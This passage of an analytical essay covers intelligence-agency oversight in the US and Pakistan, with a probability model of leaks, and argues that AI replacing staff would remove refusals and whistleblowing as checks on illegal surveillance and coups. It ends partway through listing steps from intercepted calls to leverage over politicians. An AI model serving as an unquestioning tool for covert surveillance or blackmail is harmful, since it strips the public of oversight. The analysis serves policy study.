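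On June 6, before seeing the effect, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. It is unusual for the heads of two oversight committees to suggest a way around the expiry of a law that gives Congress leverage, though they presumably feared losing valuable intelligence. The board's staff found that 63 percent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA.

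In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it to the annual defence bill without a proper debate. Congress had not restored the law by December 4.

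Meanwhile, two of the bodies that check the agencies from within the executive have lost members or leaders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. According to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026), President Trump dismissed two members without cause. Their legal challenge was still going on in November 2026. The board's April report on Section 702 lists only one member, Beth Williams, and notes that no quorum voted on it. The staff could still examine classified material and publish their findings. In 2023, when the board had all five members, a majority recommended court approval for searches about Americans. Williams dissented, and none of the members who disagreed with her remain.

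In January 2025, less than a week into his second term, Trump also fired more than a dozen inspectors general, according to American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. Shane (2025) reports in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* that they included the inspector general of the Defense Department. The NSA is part of that department. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the firings broke this law but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and fire them again.

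These dismissals make Congress more reliant on what the president and the agencies choose to tell it, which makes political misuse easier to hide, though they don't make the agencies more independent of the president. The system has not stopped working, since the Justice Department's inspector general published a critical history of the FBI's Section 702 searches nine months after the dismissals. But inspectors general who want to investigate something the White House approved have now seen how little the notice rule protects their jobs.

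## Pakistan's ISI: an intelligence service that answers to the army

The American controls all depend on elected leaders being able to punish an agency they catch disobeying. Pakistan's elected leaders often can't. The country's main intelligence agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), is formally under the prime minister, but most of its staff are soldiers. The army seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, and every prime minister knows it could do so again.

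### Who commands the ISI

The ISI dates from 1948, a year after Pakistan's independence. Until 1975 it worked for the three armed services, mainly on counterintelligence and military intelligence. That year Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, an elected prime minister, set up a political cell inside the ISI and made the agency answer to the head of government on national and political matters. After a reorganisation in 1976, the joint military headquarters kept only administrative control of the agency.

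This history comes from General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, whose statement appears in the Supreme Court of Pakistan's *Judgment in the Asghar Khan Case* (2012). Beg was defending himself against a charge that he had used the ISI to influence an election, so he had a motive to stress its duty to civilians. But *Time* described the ISI's formal position similarly in 2008, calling the agency "nominally" under the prime minister.

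Beg also said that only 7 or 8 percent of the staff were civilians and that the army supplied most of the rest. Every head of the ISI had been a serving army officer except one, Shamsur Rahman Kallu, a retired general whom Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto (Zulfikar's daughter) appointed in 1989. He left when she lost office in 1990.

An ISI officer has two principals, the army chief and the prime minister. The army chief decides the officer's next posting and promotion, and can order a court martial. The prime minister has legal authority over the agency but much less influence over its officers' careers.

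Prime ministers have tried to use their power to choose the agency's head. Grare (2015), in *The Challenges of Civilian Control Over Intelligence Agencies in Pakistan*, reports that the armed forces sidelined both Kallu and Ziauddin Butt, whom Nawaz Sharif picked in 1998. When Sharif tried to make Butt army chief in October 1999, the army overthrew Sharif. Grare traces that coup to a quarrel over policy towards India. In October 2021 the army announced that a new general would replace Faiz Hameed at the ISI. Prime Minister Imran Khan, who wanted to keep Hameed, delayed the appointment for about three weeks and then signed it.

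The law gives the agency little independence. According to Grare, no statute exempts it from the ordinary courts. Under the rules in 2012, its officers could arrest someone only through the police and with a magistrate's warrant, and they could not tap a telephone without special permission. Grare says the agencies paid little attention to these limits.

### How the agency grew

The Afghan war of the 1980s made the ISI much more powerful. The agency was the main channel for secret American support to the mujahedin, the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army, and it recruited and trained some of them itself. Afterwards, according to Time, it helped bring the Taliban to power in Afghanistan and used militant groups to fight a proxy war against India in Kashmir.

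General Zia-ul-Haq, who had taken power in the 1977 coup, was both Pakistan's president and the army's commander for nearly all of the Soviet war, so civilian supervision did little to shape the habits the ISI formed in those years. Much of the money also came from abroad, which presumably weakened the control a legislature normally gets from approving a budget.

The agency's political work grew alongside this, and civilians share the blame. Bhutto's political cell gave the ISI an official reason to take part in party politics. Beg told the Supreme Court that the ISI had made a practice of supporting election candidates on the instructions of the head of government. If he was right, politicians misused the agency first and helped build a capacity that the army could later use against elected leaders.

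### The 1990 election

On August 6, 1990, President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civilian, used his constitutional power to dismiss Benazir Bhutto's government. Lieutenant General Asad Durrani took over the ISI that month. The Islami Jamhoori Ittehad (IJI), an alliance of nine parties opposed to Bhutto, won the election on October 24, and Nawaz Sharif became prime minister.

Four years later, while ambassador to Germany, Durrani said in an affidavit that Beg had instructed him in September 1990 to give "logistic support" to the distribution of donations from Karachi businessmen to the IJI's campaign. Durrani was told that the government approved. He had officers open cover accounts in Karachi, Quetta and Rawalpindi, and a banker named Yunus Habib deposited 140 million rupees. Durrani's officers then paid politicians on instructions from Beg or, at times, from an election cell in the president's office.

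The affidavit as printed in the judgment puts the total distributed at "6.0 million" rupees. This is almost certainly a mistake for 60 million, because Durrani accounted for a remaining 80 million in a letter to Benazir Bhutto, who was by then prime minister again. He also told her that the operation had the "blessings" of the president and the "whole hearted participation" of the caretaker prime minister, and that the army high command knew about it.

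The accounts differ on who was in charge and where the rest of the money went:

| Source | Who gave the orders | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Durrani, 1994 | Beg, and sometimes the president's election cell | 60 million to an ISI fund, the remainder to special operations |
| Beg, 1997 | The president's election cell | 80 million to the ISI's special funds |
| Brigadier Hamid Saeed Akhtar, 2012 | Durrani | Sent to army headquarters |
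| Supreme Court, 2012 | The president, Beg and Durrani | 80 million reportedly in a Military Intelligence account |

Akhtar ran the Karachi office of Military Intelligence, the army's own intelligence branch. His evidence is the most detailed because he had kept a diary. On September 12, 1990, he said, Durrani told him to open six bank accounts, keep them secret and report the balances every week. The deposits began four days later. By his figures, more than 100 million of the 140 million rupees went to army headquarters in two transfers, and some of the rest paid for barracks and interrogation cells. He had assumed the money originally came from headquarters.

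Beg insisted that the accounts belonged to the ISI and that the army unit which opened them was under ISI command. The dispute was important to the generals because it affected who was responsible. But it also suggests that the boundary between the two services mattered little in practice, since officers of either would carry out Durrani's orders.

The affidavit became public on June 11, 1996, when Bhutto's interior minister read it out in the National Assembly. Five days later Asghar Khan, a retired head of the air force who led a small political party, wrote to the chief justice asking for proceedings against both generals. Beg replied that they had obeyed a "lawful command" from the president's election cell. Asghar Khan answered that a soldier has a duty to refuse an unlawful command, and cited his own refusal in 1942, when he was a young pilot with orders to machine-gun a camel caravan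 in Sindh. He saw unarmed men, women and children and flew back without firing.

The case stalled for years and resumed only after civilians returned to power in 2008. On October 19, 2012, the Supreme Court of Pakistan issued its short order in *Human Rights Case No.19 of 1996* (2012), which found that the election cell had been illegal, that Habib had provided 140 million rupees of public money, and that 60 million had gone to politicians. The judges told the government to take action against Beg and Durrani (Ghulam Ishaq Khan had died in 2006), ordered a criminal investigation of the politicians, and abolished any political cell in the ISI, Military Intelligence or the presidency.

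Very little followed. In December 2018 the Federal Investigation Agency told the court it did not have enough evidence to continue, and neither general had stood trial. Two months later the army stopped Durrani's pension, but it was punishing him for writing a book with a former head of India's foreign intelligence service. From 1994 on, Benazir Bhutto had held what Durrani himself called a "confessional statement". In the first section's model, p had reached 1 and s was still close to zero.

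The episode is hard to classify as either autonomy or misuse. On Beg's account, a president used the ISI for his own political ends and the agency obeyed. On Durrani's, the army chief gave the order and civilians approved. Durrani later offered a third version, telling the BBC in 2008 that he had taken personal responsibility for distributing the money because "it would be better if the lady did not come to power". The court blamed all three men, which fits the documents best. (Time, which reported the BBC interview, gave the year of the election as 1993. That can't be right, since Bhutto's party won that one.)

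### A weekend in July 2008

The clearest attempt to change the ISI's formal position lasted less than 24 hours. Yousuf Raza Gilani's civilian government took office in March 2008, and the United States was pressing it to control the ISI because of the agency's suspected links to militants. On July 26, as Gilani left for Washington, the government announced that the Interior Ministry would take "administrative, financial and operational control" of the ISI and the civilian Intelligence Bureau.

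On Sunday, during a stopover in London, Gilani's party claimed that people had "misinterpreted" the announcement and that it was only meant to stress better coordination. Senator Mushahid Hussain, an ally of President Pervez Musharraf, told Time that senior generals had telephoned the prime minister twice with the message, "This will create problems."

The government had handled it badly and might have got further with more patience. It consulted neither parliament nor its coalition partners, and it handed the agency to the interior minister instead of strengthening the prime minister's control. *Who Controls Pakistan’s Security Forces?*, from the United States Institute of Peace, calls the attempt a miscalculation that soured relations with a new army chief who had favoured keeping the army out of politics.

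Still, if civilians already controlled the ISI, it is odd that the generals objected so strongly to moving it from one civilian office to another. The army could tolerate the prime minister's authority over the agency as long as nobody used it, but according to Ayesha Siddiqa, a military analyst, the move would have opened the ISI's finances and operations to scrutiny.

### Grare's argument

Grare argues that the ISI's interference in politics is a result of the army's dominance over civilians. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

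1. The army wants to keep its authority over defence, foreign policy and internal security, above all relations with India.
2. While it can get its way by apparently constitutional means, it has little need of the agencies.
3. When civilians resist and a coup would be too costly, it needs other ways to weaken them, and the agencies provide these.
4. The agencies' power therefore comes from the army, and civilians can't control them without first changing the balance between themselves and the army.

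The third step implies that interference can increase as a country becomes more democratic. Grare thinks this happened after 2008, when the main parties agreed not to let the army play them off against each other. He cites the protests of 2014, when Imran Khan and the cleric Tahirul Qadri brought tens of thousands of people into Islamabad to demand Nawaz Sharif's resignation. The army stepped in as mediator, and Sharif stayed in office but lost influence over foreign policy. The evidence that the ISI helped to organise the protests is weaker, because Grare relies mostly on private remarks by Pakistani observers and on reports that only ISI cars could move freely through the blocked streets.

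A better example is the case of Hamid Mir, one of Pakistan's best-known journalists, who survived an assassination attempt in April 2014. His employer, Geo TV, blamed the ISI. The prime minister visited Mir in hospital, and the next day the army chief went to ISI headquarters to show his support for the agency's director. The Defence Ministry, part of the prime minister's own government, soon recommended closing the channel, which stayed off the air for a few weeks. Whoever shot Mir, the army chief's visit counted for more than the prime minister's.

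Courts have not done much better than prime ministers. The Supreme Court held more than 70 hearings on Balochistan, a province with a separatist insurgency where security forces have been accused of abducting and killing civilians. Grare found that the court's orders had no tangible results, though the hearings made the abuses better known.

The main objection to Grare's argument is that civilians have often wanted the ISI's help. The political cell was a civilian idea, and a civilian president was behind the 1990 operation. Grare accepts that civilians occasionally abetted the ISI's manipulation when it suited them, but he gives this little weight. He explains well why a prime minister can't stop the ISI, but less well why some haven't tried. Even if the army were much weaker, politicians might still be glad to have such an agency for themselves.

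Grare has also become less hopeful. In *Reforming the Intelligence Agencies in Pakistan's Transitional Democracy* (2009), he argued that a patient and determined government could reassert control with international help. He suggested prosecuting ISI abuses and limiting the movement of former ISI agents into civilian services. By 2015 he doubted that any degree of control was likely in the foreseeable future, and pointed out that even Chile needed years to regain control of its agencies after military rule ended.

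### A state within a state?

On Grare's account, the ISI obeys the army but is outside the control of elected leaders. Time noted in 2008 that people routinely called the agency a "state within a state". That fairly describes how it looks to a prime minister, but it is misleading if it suggests that the ISI acts independently of the army.

Faiz Hameed's case supports Grare. Hameed led the ISI from 2019 to 2021 and was close to Imran Khan. According to Khaleej Times' *Pakistan* (2025), people consider the job the second most powerful in the military. Khan lost office in April 2022, and Hameed retired early later that year. On December 11, 2025, a military court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for political activities, breaches of the Official Secrets Act, misuse of authority and causing wrongful loss to others. He was the first former ISI head to receive such a sentence. If the ISI were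 an independent power, it should have been able to protect him.

The details of the case offer less hope that the army will police the agency on the public's behalf. Dawn's *Appeal filed against ex-spymaster Faiz Hameed’s conviction by military court* (2025) explains that the political charge concerned his conduct after he had retired. The court therefore did not examine what the ISI had done in politics while he ran it. The oldest complaint came from a property developer, who alleged that in 2017 Hameed, then a major general in the ISI, organised a raid on his home and offices and forced him to pay 40 million rupees. Hameed became head of the agency two years later. The army opened its inquiry in 2024. By then he had retired, his political patron was in prison, and the Supreme Court had directed the developer to the Defence Ministry.

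The prosecution may also have been partly personal. Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief who oversaw it, had run the ISI until 2019, when Hameed replaced him, reportedly at Imran Khan's insistence. That change suggests that a prime minister can sometimes get an ISI chief moved, at least while the army's leaders accept it.

Hameed appealed in late December 2025 to a court whose members the army chief selects. According to Dawn, the chief can confirm, revise or overturn the sentence. Malik (2025) reports in *Faiz Hameed files appeal against military court sentence* that such verdicts carry no direct right of appeal to the civilian superior courts, which can review them only on narrow grounds. The elected government seemed content with this. The News reported that Rana Sanaullah, the prime minister's adviser on political affairs, praised the army's internal accountability and suggested that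 military courts should also try the politicians who had sided with Hameed.

Some evidence suggests that parts of the ISI act independently of the army. In 2008 a senior CIA official reportedly showed Pakistani leaders material suggesting that elements of the agency were working with the network of Jalaluddin Haqqani, a Taliban commander. Hameed Gul, a former head of the ISI, denied that anyone at the top had such links but said that "perhaps at the lower level there are some incidents". Such links would show independence from the army only if the officers were acting against the army chief's wishes rather than carrying out army policy, and outsiders have no good way to tell which they were doing.

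### Judges and telephones

On March 25, 2024, six of the eight judges of the Islamabad High Court wrote to the Supreme Judicial Council, the body that oversees judges' conduct. They accused intelligence officers, including members of the ISI, of trying to influence political cases. The allegations included the abduction and torture of one judge's relative and a hidden camera in another judge's home. The judges asked the council for guidance. They had the legal power to summon officials and punish contempt, but evidently did not think that using it would be enough.

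That July, the elected government gave ISI officers general permission to intercept and trace calls and messages in the interest of national security, whereas the agency had once needed permission for individual cases. Imran Khan's party and digital rights groups objected to the change.

Amnesty International's *Pakistan*, which summarises a year-long investigation published in September 2025, describes the equipment behind this power. The telecommunications regulator requires private phone companies to install the Lawful Intercept Management System, which is open to the armed forces and the ISI. It works in a few steps:

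- An officer has a phone number entered into the system.
- The system provides the phone's location, calls and text messages.
- For unencrypted websites the officer can also read the pages. For encrypted ones the officer sees only which site the person visited.

Amnesty's technologist Jurre van Bergen estimates that the system lets the government spy on more than four million people at any one time, but Amnesty gives no figure for how many people the agencies actually watch. It traced most of the technology to Utimaco, a German company, and Datafusion, an Emirati one. Pakistani law requires warrants for such surveillance, but Amnesty found that the authorities often ignored the requirement. The government did not reply to Amnesty's letters.

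No agency could employ enough people to listen to four million phones, so the ISI has had to choose its targets. AI analysis of intercepted calls could largely remove that limit. A journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned people he had called, and that he now goes months without speaking to his family.

### The law catches up with the army

In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th amendment to the constitution. It gave the army chief the additional post of Chief of Defence Forces, with authority over the navy and air force, and gave field marshals lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution. Munir, the army chief, had become a field marshal six months earlier. The amendment also created a Federal Constitutional Court, which took over constitutional cases from the Supreme Court. A petition like Asghar Khan's would presumably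 now go there.

Andreopoulos wrote in *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity* (November 2026) that the army had rarely gained so much power in recent decades, and that the government had let this happen within nine months. Pakistanis usually call joint rule by civilians and generals a "hybrid system". Daily Pakistan's *'Hybrid System not going anywhere'* (2026) quotes Khawaja Asif, a senior ruling-party politician, defending it in August.

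Appointments have followed the same pattern. Lieutenant General Asim Malik is both head of the ISI and National Security Adviser. Daily Pakistan's *DG ISI Asim Malik reportedly gets One-Year Extension as spymaster, NSA* (2026) reported in September that he would stay in both posts for another year. While he holds both, the prime minister cannot get an independent second opinion on the ISI's reports from the National Security Adviser, who would normally provide one.

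A general also runs the National Counter Terrorism Authority, which USIP once saw as an opportunity to improve civilian governance of the security services. The government appointed Major General Faisal Naseer to the post in September 2026 for three years. The authority's governing board did not meet until 2018, ten years after the authority was created, according to The Friday Times' *Can Faisal Naseer Fix Pakistan’s Broken Counter-Terrorism Architecture?* (2026).

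Intelligence Online's *L'Inter-Services Intelligence, l'agence toute-puissante qui ne répond qu'à Asim Munir* (October 2026) describes the ISI as a faithful instrument of the army chief that answers only to him. That was roughly true under earlier army chiefs too. But elected legislators have now voted for much of the army's power, so the ISI's independence from them depends less on defying the law. This hardly amounts to civilian control, because a parliament that has given up its power to punish the army chief can't easily take it back.

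### Why the FBI was different

Hoover formally reported to an Attorney General who could not manage him, and the head of the ISI formally reports to a prime minister who usually can't either. But Hoover's power came from his reputation, his files and his usefulness to presidents, and much of it ended when he died. A president who dismissed him would have risked a scandal and perhaps losing an election, while a Pakistani prime minister who confronts the ISI risks a clash with the army, as Nawaz Sharif did in 1999.

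This limits what the American remedies could do in Pakistan. A ten-year limit on the director's term would change nothing at the ISI, whose heads already change every few years without making the agency more obedient to civilians. Exposure ended many of the programmes the Church Committee studied, but it has repeatedly embarrassed the ISI and seldom stopped it. Better tools for detecting misconduct, including AI, would raise p, but Benazir Bhutto already had evidence in the form of a signed confession. An AI system that made the ISI's officers more obedient would probably make them more obedient to the army chief.

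## What happens to refusals and leaks when AI replaces staff

Asghar Khan, who challenged the ISI's election payments in court, had once refused an order to machine-gun a caravan. Any agency that relies on people to read intercepted letters, write reports or post anonymous mail runs the risk that any of them may refuse, resign or tell an outsider.

If AI did this work, fewer people would have to know about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. A leader who could replace those people with AI would no longer need their cooperation, and they would not be there to blow the whistle. The report is about coups, but an illegal surveillance programme needs far fewer people, so AI could presumably replace most of its staff sooner.

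### Staff who objected

Christopher Pyle, an Army captain who taught at the US Army Intelligence School in Maryland, learned in March 1968, shortly before his discharge, that the Army was spying on civilians at home, according to American RadioWorks' interview with him, *Chris Pyle*. On a tour, he noticed computer punch cards about people who had mostly done nothing more subversive than attend a church meeting or a college talk, according to Common Dreams (2020). He told a fellow instructor that he would write an article once he left the Army. The New York Times turned it down, but The Washington Monthly published it in January 1970, and 41 newspapers also ran it.

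Pyle's article revealed a network of more than 1,500 plainclothes agents working from 300 offices, according to History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past*. The Army began to restrict its files that June. Three former Army intelligence agents also came forward, testifying at Senator Sam Ervin's hearings in February 1971. Ervin put their statements into the Congressional Record, and Pyle went on to advise both Ervin and the Church Committee. But the surveillance continued throughout the 22 months between Pyle's discovery and his article.

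The officials who objected in March 2004 were much more senior. President Bush had to renew Stellar Wind, his secret surveillance programme, about every 45 days, and the Attorney General normally certified each renewal as lawful. That month the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that part of the programme was unlawful. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal. On March 10 two of the president's aides went to Ashcroft's bedside and asked him to sign, but he also refused. The next day Bush renewed the programme without the department's certification. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign, and on March 12 Bush gave way.

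The threat stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as records of who had emailed whom, for only a few months, until the FISA court approved it in July on a different legal basis. The warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails continued, and the public heard a full account of the dispute only when Comey testified to the Senate in 2007. These officials were resisting a president rather than an agency that had escaped his control.

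In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, wrote an open letter to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the military. They refused to take further part in actions against Palestinians in the occupied territories. They said the unit collected private information about innocent people, such as their health problems and sexual orientation, which Israel could use to pressure them into becoming informers. The letter caused a public argument in Israel, and other reservists from the unit signed a letter condemning it. The army dismissed the 43 from the reserves and is not known to have changed its surveillance.

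Bush gave way because he could not easily replace the head of the FBI and the leaders of the Justice Department in an election year, whereas the Israeli army could manage without 43 reservists. Refusal by junior staff is therefore already a fairly weak check, and AI would not weaken it much further. But one junior person with good evidence may be enough for disclosure to work, so disclosure is the check an agency would weaken most by automating its analysts.

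### Staff who went along

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. The Church Committee found that the abuses it studied mostly had proper authorisation inside the agencies, which means staff usually did what they were told. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years in FBI offices across the country. Many agents, supervisors and clerks must have handled its paperwork, but only the burglary at Media exposed it. CIA staff opened mail for 20 years, and the NSA obtained private telegrams for 28.

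The historical record mostly shows staff who believed in the work, trusted their superiors or feared for their jobs. People who worry about automation tend to assume that many employees would act as Pyle did. If staff rarely object, an agency that replaces them with AI removes only a weak check.

But this evidence probably understates how much human staff restrain an agency, because plans that officials dropped for fear that somebody would talk would not appear among the abuses. Hoover opposed the mail opening in the Huston Plan partly because he thought the press would find out. He worried about leaks even though his agents were very obedient, so a director who could run the same programme with a handful of people might have decided differently.

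### A model of leaks

Suppose that N people know about a programme that lasts t years, and that each of them has a probability q of disclosing it in any given year. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

P(no leak) = (1 − q)^(N × t)

If one person in a thousand talks each year (q = 0.001) and t is five years, the chance that a secret known to 500 people survives is 0.999 to the power of 2,500, or about 0.08. With 20 people, it is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.90. The chance rises because fewer people could talk, with no change in anyone's loyalty or fear.

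This can be combined with the first section's model of deterrence, in which the agency disobeyed once the chance of detection fell below 0.2. If superiors could find out only through leaks, the agency would reach that point once the number of people who knew fell to about 45, so it would not have to automate everything.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. People in the same agency share a culture, a director and a set of penalties, so if one stays silent, the others are likely to as well. Suppose half of all agencies have staff who never talk and the other half have staff with a q of 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but the chance that a secret known to 500 people survives for five years rises from 0.08 to about 0.50. For 20 people it hardly changes, at 0.91. Cutting the staff from 500 to 20 still helps the agency keep the secret, but by about half as much as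 it would if staff acted independently.

One person's willingness to refuse or leak can also make others more willing, so their decisions aren't independent. Pyle's article encouraged other former agents to speak, and the officials of 2004 were probably more willing to resign because their colleagues were. This matters less for secrecy, because the first leak usually does most of the damage.

The model also holds q constant as N falls. An agency that needs only 20 people can choose the 20 it trusts most, so q would probably fall too. But those 20 might understand the programme better than a clerk among 500 would, and could do more harm to it if they talked.

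### Estimates of the leak rate

The best-known attempt to measure q comes from a physicist who wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, took three real secrets that insiders exposed and worked backwards from the number of people involved and the time to exposure:

| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
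|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

The illustrative q of 0.001 is about four times the highest of these rates and 240 times the lowest, and the choice makes a great deal of difference. These are the chances that a secret survives for five years:

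| q | 500 people know | 20 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (illustrative) | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's highest) | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.00000409 (Grimes's lowest) | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

At the lowest rate, replacing 480 people with AI would gain the agency almost nothing, because its secret was already safe. (Grimes's own formula is slightly different and limits the expected number of leaks to one a year. With a q of 0.001 it gives 0.14 for 500 people and 0.91 for 20.)

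Grimes meant the rates to be low, however. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff as people who knew, although the true number was probably much smaller. If only about 120 people had known, the same calculation would give a rate of about 0.001. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts "complete guesswork" for this reason. Robbins also found a calculus error in how the model handles a changing number of conspirators. The error does not affect cases where the number stays constant, as in the tables above. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) keeps the lowest of the original rates and uses a general formula that adds up the risk over time.

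Robbins also objects that two of the three cases come from law enforcement or security agencies, where secrecy is part of the job. The point is fair against a general theory of conspiracies, but their origin makes those two cases more relevant to security agencies.

A sample of exposed secrets also leaves out the ones that people kept. Grimes accepts that this may make the estimates too high. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can work out what share of conspiracies fail without knowing how many succeeded. COINTELPRO suggests that Hagen's concern is justified. If 500 people had understood the programme and each had a q of 0.001, the chance of it going 15 years without a leak would have been less than one in a thousand. Either far fewer people understood it or FBI staff were much more discreet than that.

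Hagen adds that a conspiracy may need to stay secret only until it has achieved its purpose, and that people often do not believe a leak. In the FBI forensics case, laboratory employee Frederic Whitehurst wrote his superiors hundreds of letters between 1992 and 1997 about the laboratory's unsound methods, and they ignored him. In the model, any disclosure ends the secret, so it overstates how much protection staff provide even if q is right.

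The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Its direction is clearer, because if each person has any chance of leaking (q above zero), fewer people means fewer chances of a leak. The change would be largest in an agency whose staff leak fairly often, which is also where the human check is most valuable.

### The argument from "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about states. They think that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service, and that this dependence will weaken as AI replaces people, even if no AI system ever rebels. They describe two ways in which police forces, intelligence services and armies now restrain a government:

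- A government cannot treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly. If it does, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do.
- Security forces can refuse particular orders, either as organisations or as individuals.

Automation would weaken refusals and leaks as restraints. It would also extend surveillance, so a government could stop protests before they put real pressure on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate anyway, because they compete with each other and because AI that its owners control does not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

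This argument seems right about what citizens might lose. Its main evidence is a comparison with states that live off oil revenues, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison supports the general claim that governments respond to the people they depend on better than it supports the specific claim that staff refusals restrain agencies. The Church Committee's findings suggest that this restraint was often weak.

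The argument's implications for civilian control are less clear, because the ability to refuse orders protects elected leaders in some cases and threatens them in others. Pakistan's army used its freedom of action to overthrow elected governments. An AI workforce that obeyed the president would have destroyed the CIA's shellfish toxin when Nixon gave the order. One without a power base of its own would be of little use to another Hoover unless it answered to him.

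Automation would probably reduce disobedience by junior and middle-level staff. But it would give more freedom to whoever commands the AI, since fewer subordinates could resist or inform on them. This would increase the agency's autonomy if its director commands the AI, and make political misuse easier if the president does. Either effect would be smaller if developers trained the AI to refuse unlawful orders.

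### What AI agents can do now

How soon any of this matters depends on which jobs AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. AI has improved a lot at coding and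 mathematics through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, because a computer can check the answers.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An AI with a time horizon of eight hours cannot necessarily do every job with an eight-hour day. METR explains that its test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than real work. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections based on METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those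 in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

METR did not test intelligence work, but much of it resembles what AI agents already do well. They can write software to sort intercepted messages, search and summarise files, translate, and draft documents. An AI agent could produce the Chicago office's 217 fake housing forms in minutes, without involving a clerk who might wonder what they were for. Choosing targets and judging whether a source is lying are more like the tasks that models still do badly, though an agency that tolerates mistakes might automate these too.

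Other work still needs people:

- **Running informants:** an officer has to meet them, win their trust and often pay them in person. AI can chat with people online under a false name, but it cannot attend a political meeting.
- **Physical operations:** break-ins, hidden microphones and arrests require someone on the spot. Forethought accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks.
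- **Maintenance:** somebody has to install the equipment, repair it and give the right people access to it.

COINTELPRO relied heavily on informants, and the Huston Plan included burglary, so AI alone could not have run either. A programme based on intercepted communications could run with far fewer people, because much of the material is already digital and the agency can often collect it without going near the target.

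In Grimes's leak model, N counts only the people who know enough about a deception to expose it, not everyone the agency employs. An officer who meets one informant, or a technician who installs one device, may know very little about the programme that uses the results. In the past, analysts and supervisors had to put these pieces together, so they were well placed to notice anything illegal. AI could take over much of that work while the officer and the technician kept their jobs, so N might fall a long way before the agency's headcount did.

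Technicians can be an exception if their work gives them wide access. Edward Snowden had been a systems administrator, and an agency that relies on AI will still need people to maintain its computers.

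## How AI changes surveillance and leverage over politicians

AI that lets an agency run a programme with fewer people also lets it read more of what it collects. Security agencies have long recorded more than their staff could listen to, and this shortage of staff limited surveillance even where the law did not.

The FBI's foreign-language wiretaps are an example. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) describes linguists sorting through thousands of hours of calls to find the few that mattered, while listening for code words used by people who suspected a wiretap. By April 2004 the FBI had more than 123,000 hours of unreviewed recordings in languages associated with terrorists, all made since September 2001. It had this backlog even though its language budget had more than tripled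 in three years, to about $70 million, and it had hired over 300 more linguists, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Audit finds FBI backlog of untranslated intercepts*.

A later audit found that the FBI had not reviewed a quarter of its audio from several years of investigations (Talking Points Memo, *IG Report*). Privacy SOS puts this at 1.2 million of 4.8 million hours, nearly all of it from counterintelligence. The FBI replied that the auditors had counted some recordings twice, and that the counterterrorism backlog was 4,770 hours rather than 47,000 (*FBI faces counterterror backlog*). Such backlogs make it harder to catch terrorists, but they also give some protection to innocent people whose calls the FBI has recorded.

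### From a recording to a threat

Getting from an intercepted call to power over a politician takes roughly six steps:

1. Transcribe the call. The CIA was already using AI for transcription in 2024, according to the Aspen Institute (2024).
2. Translate it and identify the speaker. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* reports that NSA software does both automatically, in more than 90 languages.
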